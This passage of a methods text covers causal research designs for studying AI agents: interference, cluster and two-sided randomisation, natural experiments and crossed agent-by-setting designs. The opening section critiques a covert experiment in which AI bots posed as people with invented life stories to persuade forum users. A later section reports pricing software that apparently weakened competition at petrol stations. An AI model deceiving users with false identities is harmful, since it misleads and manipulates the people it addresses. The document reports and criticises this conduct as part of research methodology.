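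Ethics codes in psychology generally allow deception only if the question is important, no honest method could answer it, serious distress is unlikely and participants learn the truth afterwards. The question here was important, and the best argument for secrecy is that paid volunteers may not argue like people defending their own opinions on a forum they chose, while forum users who expect bots may become suspicious. But the researchers could have asked the moderators for permission, or recruited forum members who agreed that some of their discussions over the next few months might involve an AI. They could also have measured suspicion by telling some volunteers who their partners were, as Shirado and Christakis did.

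The invented identities are harder to defend, because a real survivor of assault might have confided in one of the bots. They also made the results harder to interpret, since a user who changed their mind might have been responding to the AI's argument or to the false life story. Telling users afterwards was difficult too, because someone can read a comment and be affected by it without leaving any trace, and researchers have duties to these readers as well.

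Many of the experiments in this section also kept something from participants, but they had agreed to be in a study, and the stakes were a few pounds or dollars. Deception of this kind is easier to justify, especially if researchers only withhold the partner's identity and reveal it at the end, as *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) did. Giving the partner a false label needs a better reason, and it can also make people less willing to believe what researchers tell them in later studies. Köbis and colleagues used no deception, and built working programs so that their descriptions of the machine agents would be true.

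## When agents affect one another's results

Shirado and Christakis could keep each group of 20 players in their colouring game apart from the others, but deployed agents usually share a market, a queue or a website with the people and agents that a researcher wants to compare them with. One unit's treatment can then change another's outcome. This is called interference, and it can make a randomised comparison misleading even when the randomisation worked.

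Suppose 1,000 buyers compete for 100 tickets, and buyers with an agent are twice as likely to get a ticket as buyers without one (all figures invented). A researcher gives agents to 500 buyers chosen at random. Of these, 13.3% get a ticket, compared with 6.7% of the others, so the agent seems to add 6.7 percentage points. But if all 1,000 buyers had agents, there would still be only 100 tickets, and each buyer's chance would be 10%, the same as if nobody had an agent.

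The 6.7 points are a direct effect, the difference an agent makes to its own user while everyone else's situation stays the same. Other people's agents also reduce the chance that a buyer without one gets a ticket, from 10% to 6.7%, which is a spillover. The effect of full deployment, which compares a market where everyone has an agent with one where nobody does, is zero for the share of buyers served. A buyer deciding whether to pay for an agent needs to know the direct effect, while the ticket site and anyone asking whether buyers as a group should pay for agents need the effect of full deployment. At €5 each, buyers would spend €5,000 in total to get the same 100 tickets.

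A larger experiment wouldn't fix this. With 100,000 buyers and 10,000 tickets, the researcher would get the same misleading 6.7 points with a smaller margin of error.

### Varying the share that gets agents

The gap does change if the researcher changes how many buyers have agents.

| Buyers with agents (invented) | Chance with an agent | Chance without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% | – |
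| 10% | 18.2% | 9.1% | 9.1 points |
| 50% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 6.7 points |
| 90% | 10.5% | 5.3% | 5.3 points |
| All | 10% | – | – |

To detect interference, a researcher can take many separate concerts, randomly assign each one a share of buyers to get agents, and then randomly pick those buyers within each concert. If there is no interference, buyers without agents should do equally well at every concert, apart from chance. In this example, their success rate falls from 9.1% to 5.3% as the share of buyers with agents rises from 10% to 90%.

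The same check is worth running on the treated buyers. If agents slow one another down by crowding one checkout while people use another, the untreated buyers' results will stay flat despite plenty of interference.

Companies often raise the share of users with agents gradually at a single site, from 10% to 50% and then to everyone. This is cheaper, but a change among the untreated users could come from the season or a news story. Assigning different shares to different markets at the same time avoids this problem, provided that buyers don't move between markets. However, the researcher needs many markets, since each one contributes only one treated share. If some markets have no agents and others have agents for everyone, the researcher can measure the effect of full deployment directly. Otherwise the researcher has to extrapolate from the shares tested.

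### How large the error can be

Online marketplaces had this problem long before AI agents. In *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference*, Holtz and Aral (2020) cite Blake and Coey's finding that ignoring interference exaggerated the effect of an eBay email campaign by a factor of about two.

*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct measurement from Airbnb. It reports a meta-experiment, which compares two ways of running the same experiment. The treatment was a higher platform fee for hosts. The researchers grouped similar listings into clusters. In a random 25% of the clusters, they assigned the fee listing by listing, and in the rest they gave every listing in a cluster the same fee.

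When listings were randomised individually, the higher fee reduced bookings by an estimated 0.345 per listing. Randomising by cluster lowered that estimate by 19.76%, to about 0.277. The first estimate was probably too large because listings compete for guests. If a guest passes over a listing with the higher fee and books a similar one with the old fee, the treated group loses a booking and the control group gains one, so the comparison counts the change twice.

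The true bias could be larger than 20%, because guests also compare listings in different clusters. The estimate also isn't very settled, since the preprint, *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020), reported 32.60%.

Holtz and colleagues also checked whether hosts were watching one another. In one month, only 13.3% of hosts searched for specific dates in their own area, and only 21.3% viewed a listing's page there. They conclude that the interference probably comes from guests choosing between listings, with little of it due to hosts copying each other. This may not hold for hosts who use pricing agents, because software can check every competitor's price each hour. The 20% figure is therefore good evidence that the bias can matter, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the bias in a market full of agents.

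### Randomising clusters

Cluster randomisation is also the usual remedy here. The researcher puts units that affect one another into the same cluster and assigns whole clusters to treatment or control. The less the clusters affect one another, the better this works. Estimates are less precise than if units were assigned individually, because there are fewer clusters than units, which is the design effect again.

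Users of a social network don't form natural clusters the way ticket buyers for different concerts do. Su and Yan (2026), in *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces*, describe how LinkedIn forms clusters to measure how a new feed for viewers affects the creators whose posts they see. If LinkedIn randomised viewers one by one, about half of every creator's audience would be treated, leaving no treated and untreated creators to compare. LinkedIn instead assigns creators to two groups at random, then puts each viewer in the group whose posts that viewer sees most.

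About 30% of the views still crossed between the groups. Dropping every creator with a crossing rate above 20% removed 85% of creators but reduced the overall rate only to 28.7%, because the dropped creators' viewers kept seeing other creators' posts. A better method was to drop only the creators with the highest crossing rates, reassign their viewers and repeat. After five rounds, the crossing rate was 17.5%, and 83% of creators and 68% of viewers remained. These figures don't match the threefold reduction claimed in the abstract. Well-connected creators were more likely to be dropped, so Su and Yan reweight the results to represent all creators.

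They also correct for the crossing that remains:

corrected effect = observed effect ÷ (treated share of treated creators' audience − treated share of control creators' audience)

If 20% of each audience is in the wrong group, the divisor is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the correction multiplies the observed effect by about 1.67. It assumes that each treated viewer adds the same amount, that nothing spreads beyond a viewer's direct contacts, and that the network stays stable during the experiment.

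It also assumes that creators don't compete. On LinkedIn, mixing the groups makes the effect look too small, but in the ticket market, competition makes it look too large. Applying this correction to the ticket experiment would therefore increase an estimate that was already too high. Researchers need to know how the units affect one another before they choose a correction.

### Switching the whole market on and off

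If no clusters are separate enough, for example because all buyers use one site, the researcher can run a switchback experiment. This treats the entire market in randomly chosen periods and nobody in the others. If the ticket site sells a similar concert every evening, the researcher could toss a coin each evening to decide whether all buyers or none have agents. Comparing the evenings would correctly show that 10% of buyers get tickets either way.

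The method depends on one period not affecting the next. Buyers who miss out on Tuesday may come back on Wednesday, so if agents changed who missed out, they would also change who is buying on Wednesday. Longer periods reduce this carryover, as does ignoring the first part of each period, but both leave less data. Each evening counts as one observation, so sixty evenings give only 60, however many people bought tickets.

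Carryover rules out switchbacks in some markets. Holtz and colleagues note that Airbnb guests often return to the site over days or weeks before they book. Su and Yan reject the design for LinkedIn because creators adjust their posting habits slowly, so the effects of a treated period would continue into the next control period. An agent with a memory may also cause carryover by continuing to use what it learned while the feature was on.

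### Randomising both sides of a market

In a market, the researcher can randomise buyers and sellers separately and switch a feature on only for pairs in which both are treated. For example, if a marketplace introduces agents that bargain over the price, the researcher can treat half the buyers and half the sellers, so that the agents bargain only when a treated buyer deals with a treated seller.

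| Purchases per 1,000 buyer–seller pairs (invented) | Seller treated | Seller not treated |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer treated | 60 | 35 |
| Buyer not treated | 45 | 50 |

Only the pairs in the top left cell can bargain. Without interference, the other three cells would be equal apart from chance, so the differences between them are evidence of interference. Treated buyers purchase less from untreated sellers than untreated buyers do (35 against 50), a buyer spillover of −15. This is presumably because they switch to sellers they can bargain with. The seller spillover is 45 − 50 = −5.

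total effect = 60 − 50 = +10

direct effect = 60 − 35 − 45 + 50 = +30

The direct effect and the two spillovers add up to the total effect (30 − 15 − 5 = 10). A researcher who compared the bargaining pairs with all the others would report 60 − 43.3, or about 17, and overstate the total effect by two-thirds.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Causal inference in two-sided randomization designs* that in large samples an ordinary regression gives valid estimates of these effects, as long as the standard errors allow for dependence among pairs that share a buyer or a seller. The proof assumes local interference, which means that a pair's result can depend only on whether that pair can bargain and on how many of the buyer's and the seller's other pairs can.

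This assumption may fail in the bottom right cell. If treated buyers all go to treated sellers, the untreated sellers have more stock left for untreated buyers, and the 50 is higher than it would be in a market without bargaining. The total effect of +10 also comes from a market where treated buyers could bargain with only half the sellers, so letting everyone bargain could have a different effect.

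According to *Regression Adjustments for Double Randomization in Two-Sided Marketplaces* (Sudijono, Lei and colleagues, 2026), these experiments can have low statistical power, especially if one side of the market is small. Adjusting for earlier purchases by the same pairs can increase power. Some treatments don't fit the design, such as a seller's pricing agent that sets one public price for every buyer.

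### Which side to randomise

*One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (Johari and Murthy, 2026) argues that a researcher who can randomise only one side should choose the smaller one, which the paper calls the short side, even though the larger one provides more units.

Johari and Murthy model a market in which customers arrive one at a time and each books at most one of the listings still available. Each listing can take one customer, and no booking is refused. Johari and Murthy prove that as the market grows and one side becomes tiny relative to the other, the bias from randomising the smaller side becomes negligible compared with the largest effect the treatment could have. The bias from randomising the larger side can remain of the same order of magnitude as that largest effect.

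When listings are scarce, the reason is the same as in the ticket market. Nearly every ticket sells with or without the treatment, so comparing treated and untreated tickets would correctly show almost no difference. Comparing treated and untreated buyers would instead show which group took tickets from the other.

When customers are scarce, they rarely want the same listing. If 100 customers choose at random among 10,000 equally attractive rooms, there are 4,950 pairs of customers, and the expected number of pairs who pick the same room is 4,950 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.5. With only 200 rooms it would be about 25. Customers who concentrate on a few popular listings would also pick the same room more often, so the result requires that they don't.

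The larger sample on the long side helps less than it seems, because the number of bookings can't exceed the size of the short side. One thousand buyers still produce at most 100 ticket sales. Under some further conditions, Johari and Murthy prove that randomising the short side gives a variance of no larger order than randomising the long side. Their result concerns how fast the variance shrinks as markets grow, so in a particular market randomising the short side could still give a noisier estimate.

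The evidence is entirely mathematical, and it doesn't show how lopsided a real market must be for the advice to work. The Airbnb study offers a little support from the field. Its estimated bias from randomising sellers was greater in areas where customers were scarce, making sellers the long side, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The advice also can't be followed when the treatment applies only to the long side, as when buyers outnumber tickets and the treatment is a buying agent.

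### Modelling exposure

Researchers can also model the interference. They decide in advance which features of other units' treatment could affect a unit, and combine these into a measure of exposure. For a delivery agent, this might be the share of other agents on the same street that use the new routing software. The researchers then compare units that differ in exposure as well as in their own treatment.

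Kim, Byun and Jang (2026), in *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*, use this approach to choose where a ride-hailing company should pay drivers bonuses. Bonuses attract drivers to one zone but may draw them away from neighbouring zones, so a plan that increases trips overall could leave some passengers waiting longer. The company therefore sets a guardrail, a limit on how many trips the worst-served zones may lose. A zone's exposure is the share of its neighbouring zones that have bonuses.

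The company first runs many rounds in which it assigns the bonuses at random. It uses half the rounds to propose plans and the other half to test them. Testing is difficult because a plan may put a zone in a situation that rarely occurred in the data, such as having no bonus while four of its six neighbours have one. Kim and colleagues estimate the result from similar situations, then subtract an allowance for the error this could cause, as well as the usual margin for chance. They pick the plan with the highest estimated gain among those that still stay within the limit, or make no change if none does.

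The researchers prove that the allowance covers the error for any number of rounds, and that the risk of choosing an unsafe plan stays near or below a chosen level as the number of rounds grows. Both results assume random assignment, a correct exposure measure and known limits on how sharply outcomes can change with exposure. The second also needs independent rounds. In practice, the researchers estimated those limits by a rule of thumb, and in their main simulations the estimated limits were wide enough for only 48% of the protected zones.

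The simulations used demand data from 3.1 million New York trips, but the effects of the bonuses were invented. With six months of data, in a scenario where only the worst-served zones lost trips to their neighbours, the method made 2 unsafe choices out of 3,571 (0.06%), while a rule that used the estimates without any margin made 755 out of 4,722 (16%). But the cautious method made no change in about a quarter of the runs and gained 43% fewer trips on average.

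That protection disappeared when the exposure measure was wrong. In simulations where losses followed the flow of trips rather than the borders between zones, 56% of choices were unsafe. A built-in check for missing spillovers lowered this only to 40%. Listing neighbours in advance is harder for agents with internet access than for taxis. A map of which agents shared a network would probably have missed the public messages that linked the agents in AISI's hacking exercise.

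### When nobody knows which users are people

A platform may want to know how a change affects its human users but be unable to tell which accounts are human. Bots also respond to the change, and people respond to the bots. In *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026) estimate how much the average outcome for humans alone would change if every account, human or AI, received the treatment.

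The researcher first estimates the probability that each account is human, for example with a bot detector. The accounts are then grouped so that some groups are mostly human and others mostly AI, and groups of each kind differ in how often their members received the treatment. Next, the researcher fits a model that predicts each group's average outcome over time from its human share, its own treatment, and the treatment and earlier outcomes of the whole population. With the human share set to 100%, the researcher uses the model to project outcomes if everyone is treated and if nobody is. The difference is the estimated effect on people.

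Overman and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the population grows. The proof assumes that the probabilities are correct on average, that the accounts' influences on one another follow a bell-shaped distribution, and that the treated share varies over time.

The test of the method used a simulated dating forum with 200 users, half of them bots. The treatment added a couple's success story to a user's feed, and the outcome was how many of four threads the user liked or replied to. The story raised that number by 0.505 for simulated humans and lowered it by 0.418 for bots, so the average effect was 0.043. Ordinary estimates were close to zero. When the simulated detector misclassified about 2% of accounts, the new method's estimates were off by 0.037 on average.

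One of the ordinary estimates used only accounts that were more likely to be human than not, which excluded nearly all the bots, but it was still near zero. Most of the effect on the "humans" therefore probably came from what other users posted or from earlier rounds, so identifying the bots would not have been enough.

No people took part in this simulation; Claude Sonnet 4.5 played both the "humans" and the bots. It was instructed to play humans who were motivated by success stories and bots that found positive posts naive, so their opposite reactions were largely built in. The simulated detector's errors were also random, unlike those of a real one. If the bots that a real detector misses react differently from the ones it catches, the estimate for humans will be wrong, and a larger population won't correct it.

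## Learning from outages, rule changes and uneven adoption

Most researchers can't decide who gets an agent. They can instead use natural experiments, such as when an agent breaks down, a website changes its rules, or some companies adopt an agent years before their competitors. Without random assignment, they have to argue that the comparison shows what would have happened without the change.

### One forum before and after a change

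Suppose a forum for agents limits how often they may post, and posts per agent fall from 40 one week to 15 the next (all figures in this example are invented). Subtracting 40 from 15 gives an estimated effect of −25, which assumes that agents would have kept posting 40 times a week without the limit. If the weekly count had already been falling by 2 each week, the researcher should have expected 38 posts without the limit, and the estimate becomes −23.

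An interrupted time series makes this correction systematically. The researcher measures the outcome at regular intervals, fits a line to the values before the change, extends the line past the change and subtracts:

effect in week *t* = observed value in week *t* − value projected from the earlier trend

The key assumption is that the earlier trend would have continued without the change. The data before the change must cover enough time to tell a trend from noise, and should cover whole weeks if agents post less at weekends. Several weeks of data after the change also help distinguish a sudden drop from a gradual one.

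Neighbouring weeks tend to be alike, so a calculation that treats them as independent will make the estimate look more precise than it is. One safeguard is to repeat the calculation for earlier weeks in which nothing happened and see how often it produces a drop as large as 23.

### Adding a forum that did not change

If the developer of a popular model raised its prices in the same week, agents everywhere might post less, and an analyst using only the forum's time series would attribute the whole drop to the forum's new limit. Difference in differences deals with this by subtracting the change in posting on a similar forum that kept its rules.

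| Posts per agent (invented) | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum that adds a limit after week 4 | 46 | 44 | 42 | 40 | 15 |
| Forum that keeps its rules | 44 | 42 | 40 | 38 | 30 |

effect = (15 − 40) − (30 − 38) = −25 + 8 = −17

The second forum lost 8 posts per agent, compared with the 2 expected from its own trend. Something that presumably affected both forums caused the additional loss of 6, which the time-series estimate wrongly included in the effect of the limit.

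The key assumption, usually called parallel trends, is that the two forums would have changed by the same amount without the limit. The forums can start at different levels, but if the levels are far apart, the researcher has to decide whether to compare changes in numbers or in percentages. For example, if the second forum had fallen from 380 posts per agent to 300, subtracting its loss of 80 from the first forum's starting level would imply that the first forum would have ended up at −40 without the limit.

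The limit also mustn't affect the second forum. If agents that reach the limit post there instead, the second forum's figure will be too high and the effect will look too large. And with only two forums, the researcher can't tell how often forums drift 17 posts apart without a rule change. Adding more forums that kept their rules would give some idea of this.

### When Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bot went down

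When an agent goes down, usually at a time nobody chose, researchers can see what happens without it. ClueBot NG, one of the most active anti-vandalism bots on the English Wikipedia, went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these outages to study how Wikipedia controls the quality of edits.

During the outages, damaging edits took almost twice as long to revert. Editors reverted a significantly smaller share of the edits made in those periods, but they eventually caught up. In a short post about the study, Geiger (2013) writes that the outages tested a claim he had made in several papers, that bots were critical to Wikipedia's operation. The results support this claim only in part, because people took over the bot's work but did it far more slowly. Someone who only counted ClueBot NG's reverts would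 have credited the bot with all of them, even though its main contribution was speed.

Four outages are much better evidence than one, because a school holiday might explain one slow fortnight but is unlikely to coincide with the bot's absence four times. The main worry is that something about the edits caused the outages. For instance, a surge of vandalism could have both crashed the bot and slowed the human editors. A researcher can check for this by counting damaging edits just before each outage.

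The result also applies only to absences of days or weeks. If ClueBot NG had disappeared permanently, volunteers might have tired of the extra work, or someone might have written a replacement.

### Six rule changes on Moltbook

Agents on Moltbook fetch a checklist from the site's server when their heartbeat wakes them, so the site can change the instructions of thousands of agents by editing one file. *Form Without Function* treats such edits as natural experiments. To find them, its researchers compared 41 successive snapshots of the site's three instruction files from the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. They found six changes within their 40 days of data, and generally compared the seven days before each with the seven days after.

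| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Median wait for a first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds |
| 8 February | In an agent's first 24 hours, at most 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community | First-day actions per new agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
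| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Crypto posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | A maths puzzle before a post becomes public, and looser rules on following | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with replies first and no posting just because time has passed | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

The paper concludes that hard limits changed behaviour immediately, while agents ignored soft guidance until it became an explicit step in the checklist. This is plausible, because an agent works through the checklist on every visit but may not reread advice in another file. Upvoting is the best example of guidance that became a checklist step. One file had long mentioned it, but it was added to the checklist only in March. The share of comments with upvotes then rose from 4.4% to 4.8%.

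That rise is small and based on four days of data. The share of posts with upvotes fell slightly over the same period, from 62.5% to 60.9%. Authors took part in about the same share of their own threads as before (12.7%, compared with 13.1%), although the new checklist made replying in those threads the top priority.

The results for hard limits are larger but no easier to interpret. An agent that kept to 100 comments a day could have written about 4,000 in 40 days, but the busiest agent performed 58,995 actions. Unless most of those were posts, the site wasn't enforcing its limit. New agents also averaged 3.57 posts on their first active day, above their cap of 3. Some may have registered well before they first posted, so that part of that day fell outside the restricted period.

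Nearly all of the fall in new agents' activity was in comments, which dropped from about 29 per agent to 0.4. At that average, at most 2% of new agents could have reached the cap of 20 comments, so the cap could explain the fall only if a few very busy new agents had written nearly all the earlier comments. Comments also fell across the whole site, from a peak of 2.2 million in a day around 5 February to under 10,000 a day on 11 and 12 February. A limit on new agents can't explain why older ones stopped commenting. Comparing new and older agents over the same dates would show how much of the fall was specific to new agents.

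For the crypto rule, the paper's own figures allow a rough comparison of this kind. Crypto made up 40.5% of posts in the main community before the change and 35.7% afterwards, so other posts there must have fallen from about 35,300 a day to about 7,500:

change in crypto posts = 4,167 ÷ 24,055 − 1 ≈ −83%

change in other posts = 7,500 ÷ 35,300 − 1 ≈ −79%

If crypto posts had fallen by the same percentage as the others, there would have been about 5,100 a day. The actual number was roughly 18% lower, which is a more believable estimate of the rule's effect than 83%. Comparing the drops in numbers of posts instead of percentages would make it look as if the ban had added about 7,900 crypto posts a day, because the other posts started from a higher level.

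### Does a change in behaviour reveal its cause?

*Form Without Function* attributes the agents' habits to the instructions if they shifted after an edit, as the volume of posts did, and to the model if they persisted through all six edits, as the flattering tone and the near-identical profiles did.

The study lacks the comparison needed for the first inference, because no similar platform kept its instructions unchanged over the same weeks. Each of the six changes came within a week of another, so the seven-day windows overlap with other changes. The first change also coincided with the start of the 44-hour shutdown. Posts fell in March just after the surge that followed the February puzzle, but stayed above their level before that surge. The new checklist may have halved posting, as the paper claims, or the surge may have been ending anyway.

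The set of active agents also changed. Of the agents with at least five actions, 92.7% had stopped acting more than two days before the data ended. A before-and-after comparison therefore covers partly different agents, and a researcher should repeat it with only those active in both periods.

Persistence is no better as evidence that the model causes a habit, because a habit can also persist when the instruction behind it never changes. For example, over 63% of all posts in the paper's data went to the main community, and the researchers trace this partly to the instruction files, where every example post named that community in all 41 snapshots. They also list agents' absence from threads they started as model-driven, but elsewhere attribute it to the lack of a checklist step telling agents to look for replies.

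The agents' persistent habits could also come from their own persona files, which Moltbook's edits didn't touch. To show that the flattering tone comes from the model, someone would have to change the model while keeping the instructions fixed, or tell the agents to be blunt and see if they stay flattering. Moltbook is unusually well placed to test instructions, because its server could randomly assign each agent one of two versions of the checklist.

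### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Companies often adopt software at different times without announcing it. Pricing algorithms became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used them. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) inferred adoption from the stations' public prices. The same methods would work for agents that set prices, although the algorithms in this study were not language-model agents.

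Assad and colleagues looked for structural breaks, dates on which a station's pricing behaviour changed abruptly and stayed changed. To find one, a researcher splits a station's record at each possible date, fits a separate pattern to each side, and checks whether any split fits much better than chance would allow. A hypothetical station that changed its price five times a day until May and nine times a day afterwards would have a break in May. Most of the breaks they found were around the time the software became widely available, which supports their reading that the software caused them. Some could still have had another cause, such as a new manager.

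The signs used to identify adopters should differ from the outcome, which here was the station's margin, roughly the gap between what it charges for fuel and what it pays for it. If the researchers had identified adopters by a jump in margins, they would have found that adoption raises margins even if it did not.

Adopters may also have been different from the start. A station might buy the software because a new competitor has opened nearby, which would affect its margin anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used the decision of the brand's headquarters as an instrument, something that makes adoption more likely but is unrelated to conditions at the individual station. Suppose that when headquarters adopts, the share of its stations using the software rises by 50 percentage points and their average margin rises by 0.4 cents a litre, compared with other brands (invented figures):

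effect of adoption = 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 cents a litre

This is the calculation used earlier for customers who asked for a person instead of the agent, and it has the same weakness because it assumes that headquarters' decision affects margins only through the software. If the brands that bought the software also renovated their stations that year, the software's estimated effect would include the effect of the renovations.

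Comparing stations with and without competitors helps with this problem. Adoption raised margins only at stations with a competitor in their local market, whereas renovation or software that predicted demand better should have raised them at stations without one too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when all of them had adopted. A 2020 working-paper version listed under Assad reports average increases of 9% in markets with competition and 28% in two-station markets where both adopted. On a hypothetical margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase is about 2.2 cents.

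This pattern is good evidence that the software weakened competition, but it doesn't show how. The algorithms may have learned separately that undercutting a rival is unprofitable. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article based on the study, also discuss hub-and-spoke coordination, in which adopters coordinate through a shared software supplier. Margins would rise in both cases. The researchers knew of no direct evidence that any of the companies had behaved anticompetitively.

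The result in two-station markets shows that averages can mislead in studies of agents. A researcher who looked only at markets with a single adopter would have found no effect on margins and might have told a regulator not to worry.

### Warning signs and how to check them

| Warning sign | Why it misleads | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Trends differed before the change | The gap would have widened or narrowed anyway | Plot both groups over a long earlier period, and repeat the analysis with a false date |
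| Something else changed at the same time | The estimate combines both effects | List every dated change, and look at a group or outcome that only the other change could affect |
| People or agents anticipated the change | The "before" period already contains part of the response | Look for movement after the announcement, and use an earlier period as the baseline |
| Adopters were already different | The difference may come from whatever made them adopt | Compare outcomes before adoption, use later adopters as the comparison, or find an instrument |

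In the invented forum example, placing a false change after week 2 gives (42 − 44) − (40 − 42) = 0, as it should. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because noise in a few weeks of data can easily hide a difference in trends.

In studies of AI agents, a model update is the change most likely to coincide with a forum's rule change. If the developer updates a model on the day the forum changes its rules, every agent using that model may behave differently, including those on the comparison forum. Subtracting the comparison forum's change removes the update's effect only if both forums have a similar mix of models. A researcher who can identify the models should compare agents that use the same one.

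When people know about a change in advance, their reaction can make its effect look larger than it is. If the forum announces its limit a week ahead and operators hurry to post before it starts, posts per agent might rise from 40 to 52 before falling to 15. Comparing with the last week before the limit would show a drop of 37, although the drop from the normal level is 25. Planned maintenance can cause the same problem, but a sudden outage rarely does.

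Adopters often differ from non-adopters because they adopt when things are going badly. Suppose the furniture shop normally gets 300 complaints a week, gets 420 after a supplier sends the wrong screws, and installs its agent the following Monday. When complaints return to 300, the agent will seem to have cut them by 29%. Comparing the shop with others that had a similarly bad week but installed an agent later would reveal the mistake.

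Later adopters can serve as a comparison group only until they adopt. After that, some common regressions also compare them with earlier adopters, which is a problem if an agent's effect grows over time. Suppose the first shop's agent adds another 2 points to its resolution rate in the same month that a second shop's new agent adds 5. Subtracting the first shop's gain from the second's puts the new agent's effect at 3 points instead of 5. Comparing each new adopter only with shops that don't yet have an agent avoids this error.

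## Crossing agents with settings to separate their effects

Edits to Moltbook's instruction files couldn't show which of its agents' habits came from the model. A more direct method is to put different agents in the same setting and the same agents in different settings. Biologists have long done this with plants to find out, for example, whether a mountain plant is short because of its genes or the cold.

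In a common garden experiment, a biologist grows plants from different places side by side. They share the soil and the weather, so lasting differences between them come from the plants themselves. In a reciprocal transplant, the biologist grows each kind of plant in each place. In the 1930s and 1940s, for example, Jens Clausen, David Keck and William Hiesey cut yarrow plants into pieces and grew a piece of each at three altitudes in California. The tallest plant at one altitude was often not the tallest at another.

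A common garden for AI models puts several of them in one scaffold and one setting, with the same instructions, memory and tools. Tannenbaum's comparison of two models in a shared sales scaffold came close to this. The reciprocal transplant corresponds to a crossed design, which puts every agent in every setting. AI researchers have an advantage over biologists because they can run exact copies of an agent in several settings on the same day. But an agent that has spent a month on one forum takes its memory files to the next, so each copy should start with the same files unless the study is about the effect of the agent's history. Copies on the same forum may also interfere with one another by reading each other's posts.

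Biologists often transplant plants to see whether they grow best in their home environment. Similarly, a model may perform best in its developer's own scaffold if the developer trained it there. Testing two companies' models in only one company's scaffold could favour that company's model, so it is better to test both models in both scaffolds.

### Splitting a 22-point gap

Suppose two agents, A and B, each post on a moderated forum and an unmoderated one, and a researcher measures the share of posts that break the rules.

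| Rule-breaking posts (invented) | Moderated forum | Unmoderated forum |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2% | 10% |
| Agent B | 4% | 24% |

A researcher who has seen A only on the moderated forum and B only on the unmoderated one would observe rates of 2% and 24%. No statistical method can divide the 22-point gap between agent and forum, because the two always changed together. Some software will print an estimate anyway, but that estimate comes from the assumptions built into the analysis.

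With all four cells, the researcher can calculate

average agent effect = [(4 − 2) + (24 − 10)] ÷ 2 = 8 points

average setting effect = [(10 − 2) + (24 − 4)] ÷ 2 = 14 points

interaction effect = (24 − 10) − (4 − 2) = 12 points

How much of the 22-point gap between A's 2% and B's 24% is attributed to the agent, and how much to the forum, depends on which factor changes first. So the fact that 8 and 14 add up to 22 doesn't show that the agent caused 8 points of the gap and the forum 14.

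| Changed first | Part due to the agent | Part due to the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, then setting | 2 points | 20 points |
| Setting, then agent | 14 points | 8 points |

Changing only the agent adds 2 points, and changing only the forum adds 8. Another 12 points appear only when both change. If the two are changed one at a time, all 12 are attributed to whichever changes second. Averaging the two orders splits the 12 equally between the agent and the forum, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't reflect anything that happens on the forums.

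The interaction also matters for decisions. On the unmoderated forum, replacing B with A would lower the rate by 14 points, and moderating B's posts would lower it by 20. Doing both would lower it by 22 points, rather than the 34 you would get by adding the two effects.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. Removing moderation multiplies A's rate by 5 and B's by 6, so the effects are similar when measured as ratios. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, prefer odds ratios to differences in percentage points, because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than one from 50% to 54%. Without moderation, A's odds of breaking a rule are 5.4 times as high. If B's odds had risen by the same factor, B's rate would have been 18.5% instead of 24%, so some interaction remains on the odds scale. Moderators who have to delete the posts will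 probably care more about percentage points. When a setting raises one agent's rate and lowers another's, the interaction remains on all of these scales.

### Shares of variance and shares of the cause

Researchers often summarise a crossed study by reporting the percentage of variance (the average squared distance from the mean) associated with each factor. The approach comes from genetics. According to *Genotype by environment interaction and breeding for robustness in livestock*, the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced variance in 1918 to divide up the differences among organisms by cause, and at first thought the environment contributed almost nothing. The biologist Lancelot Hogben insisted that particular combinations of heredity and environment were a separate source of variation.

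The geneticist Richard Lewontin criticised the use of such percentages to explain racial differences in IQ, and then made the general argument against them in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974). According to *Diversity and its causes*, an article on his work, he objected that the percentages depend on which genotypes and environments are in the population sampled, and in what proportions. They therefore can't measure how much each factor contributes to the trait in general.

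The table below illustrates this with the two forums. Each agent writes half the posts on each forum. The shares are fractions of the variance in the four rates, excluding chance differences between individual posts.

| Posts from the unmoderated forum (invented) | Agent's share | Setting's share | Interaction's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22% | 66% | 12% |
| 90% | 66% | 29% | 5% |

The agent's share of the variance triples, although no agent behaves differently on either forum. In the second row, most posts come from the same forum, so the setting varies less and accounts for less of the variance. If every post came from the unmoderated forum, the setting's share would be zero, although moderating that forum would still prevent most of the rule-breaking.

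Freese (2006) wrote in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation* that several of the correct observations in Lewontin's article were still under-appreciated thirty-two years later.

A researcher can still report the four rates, the difference between the agents on each forum and the effect of any change that somebody could make. Shares of variance are useful for prediction if the researcher states which agents and settings they cover. For example, when posts are split equally between the forums, knowing the forum helps more than knowing the agent to predict how often rules get broken.

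### Repeated runs and sampled settings

The usual statistical model for a crossed study is

*Y* = mean + agent + setting + interaction + error

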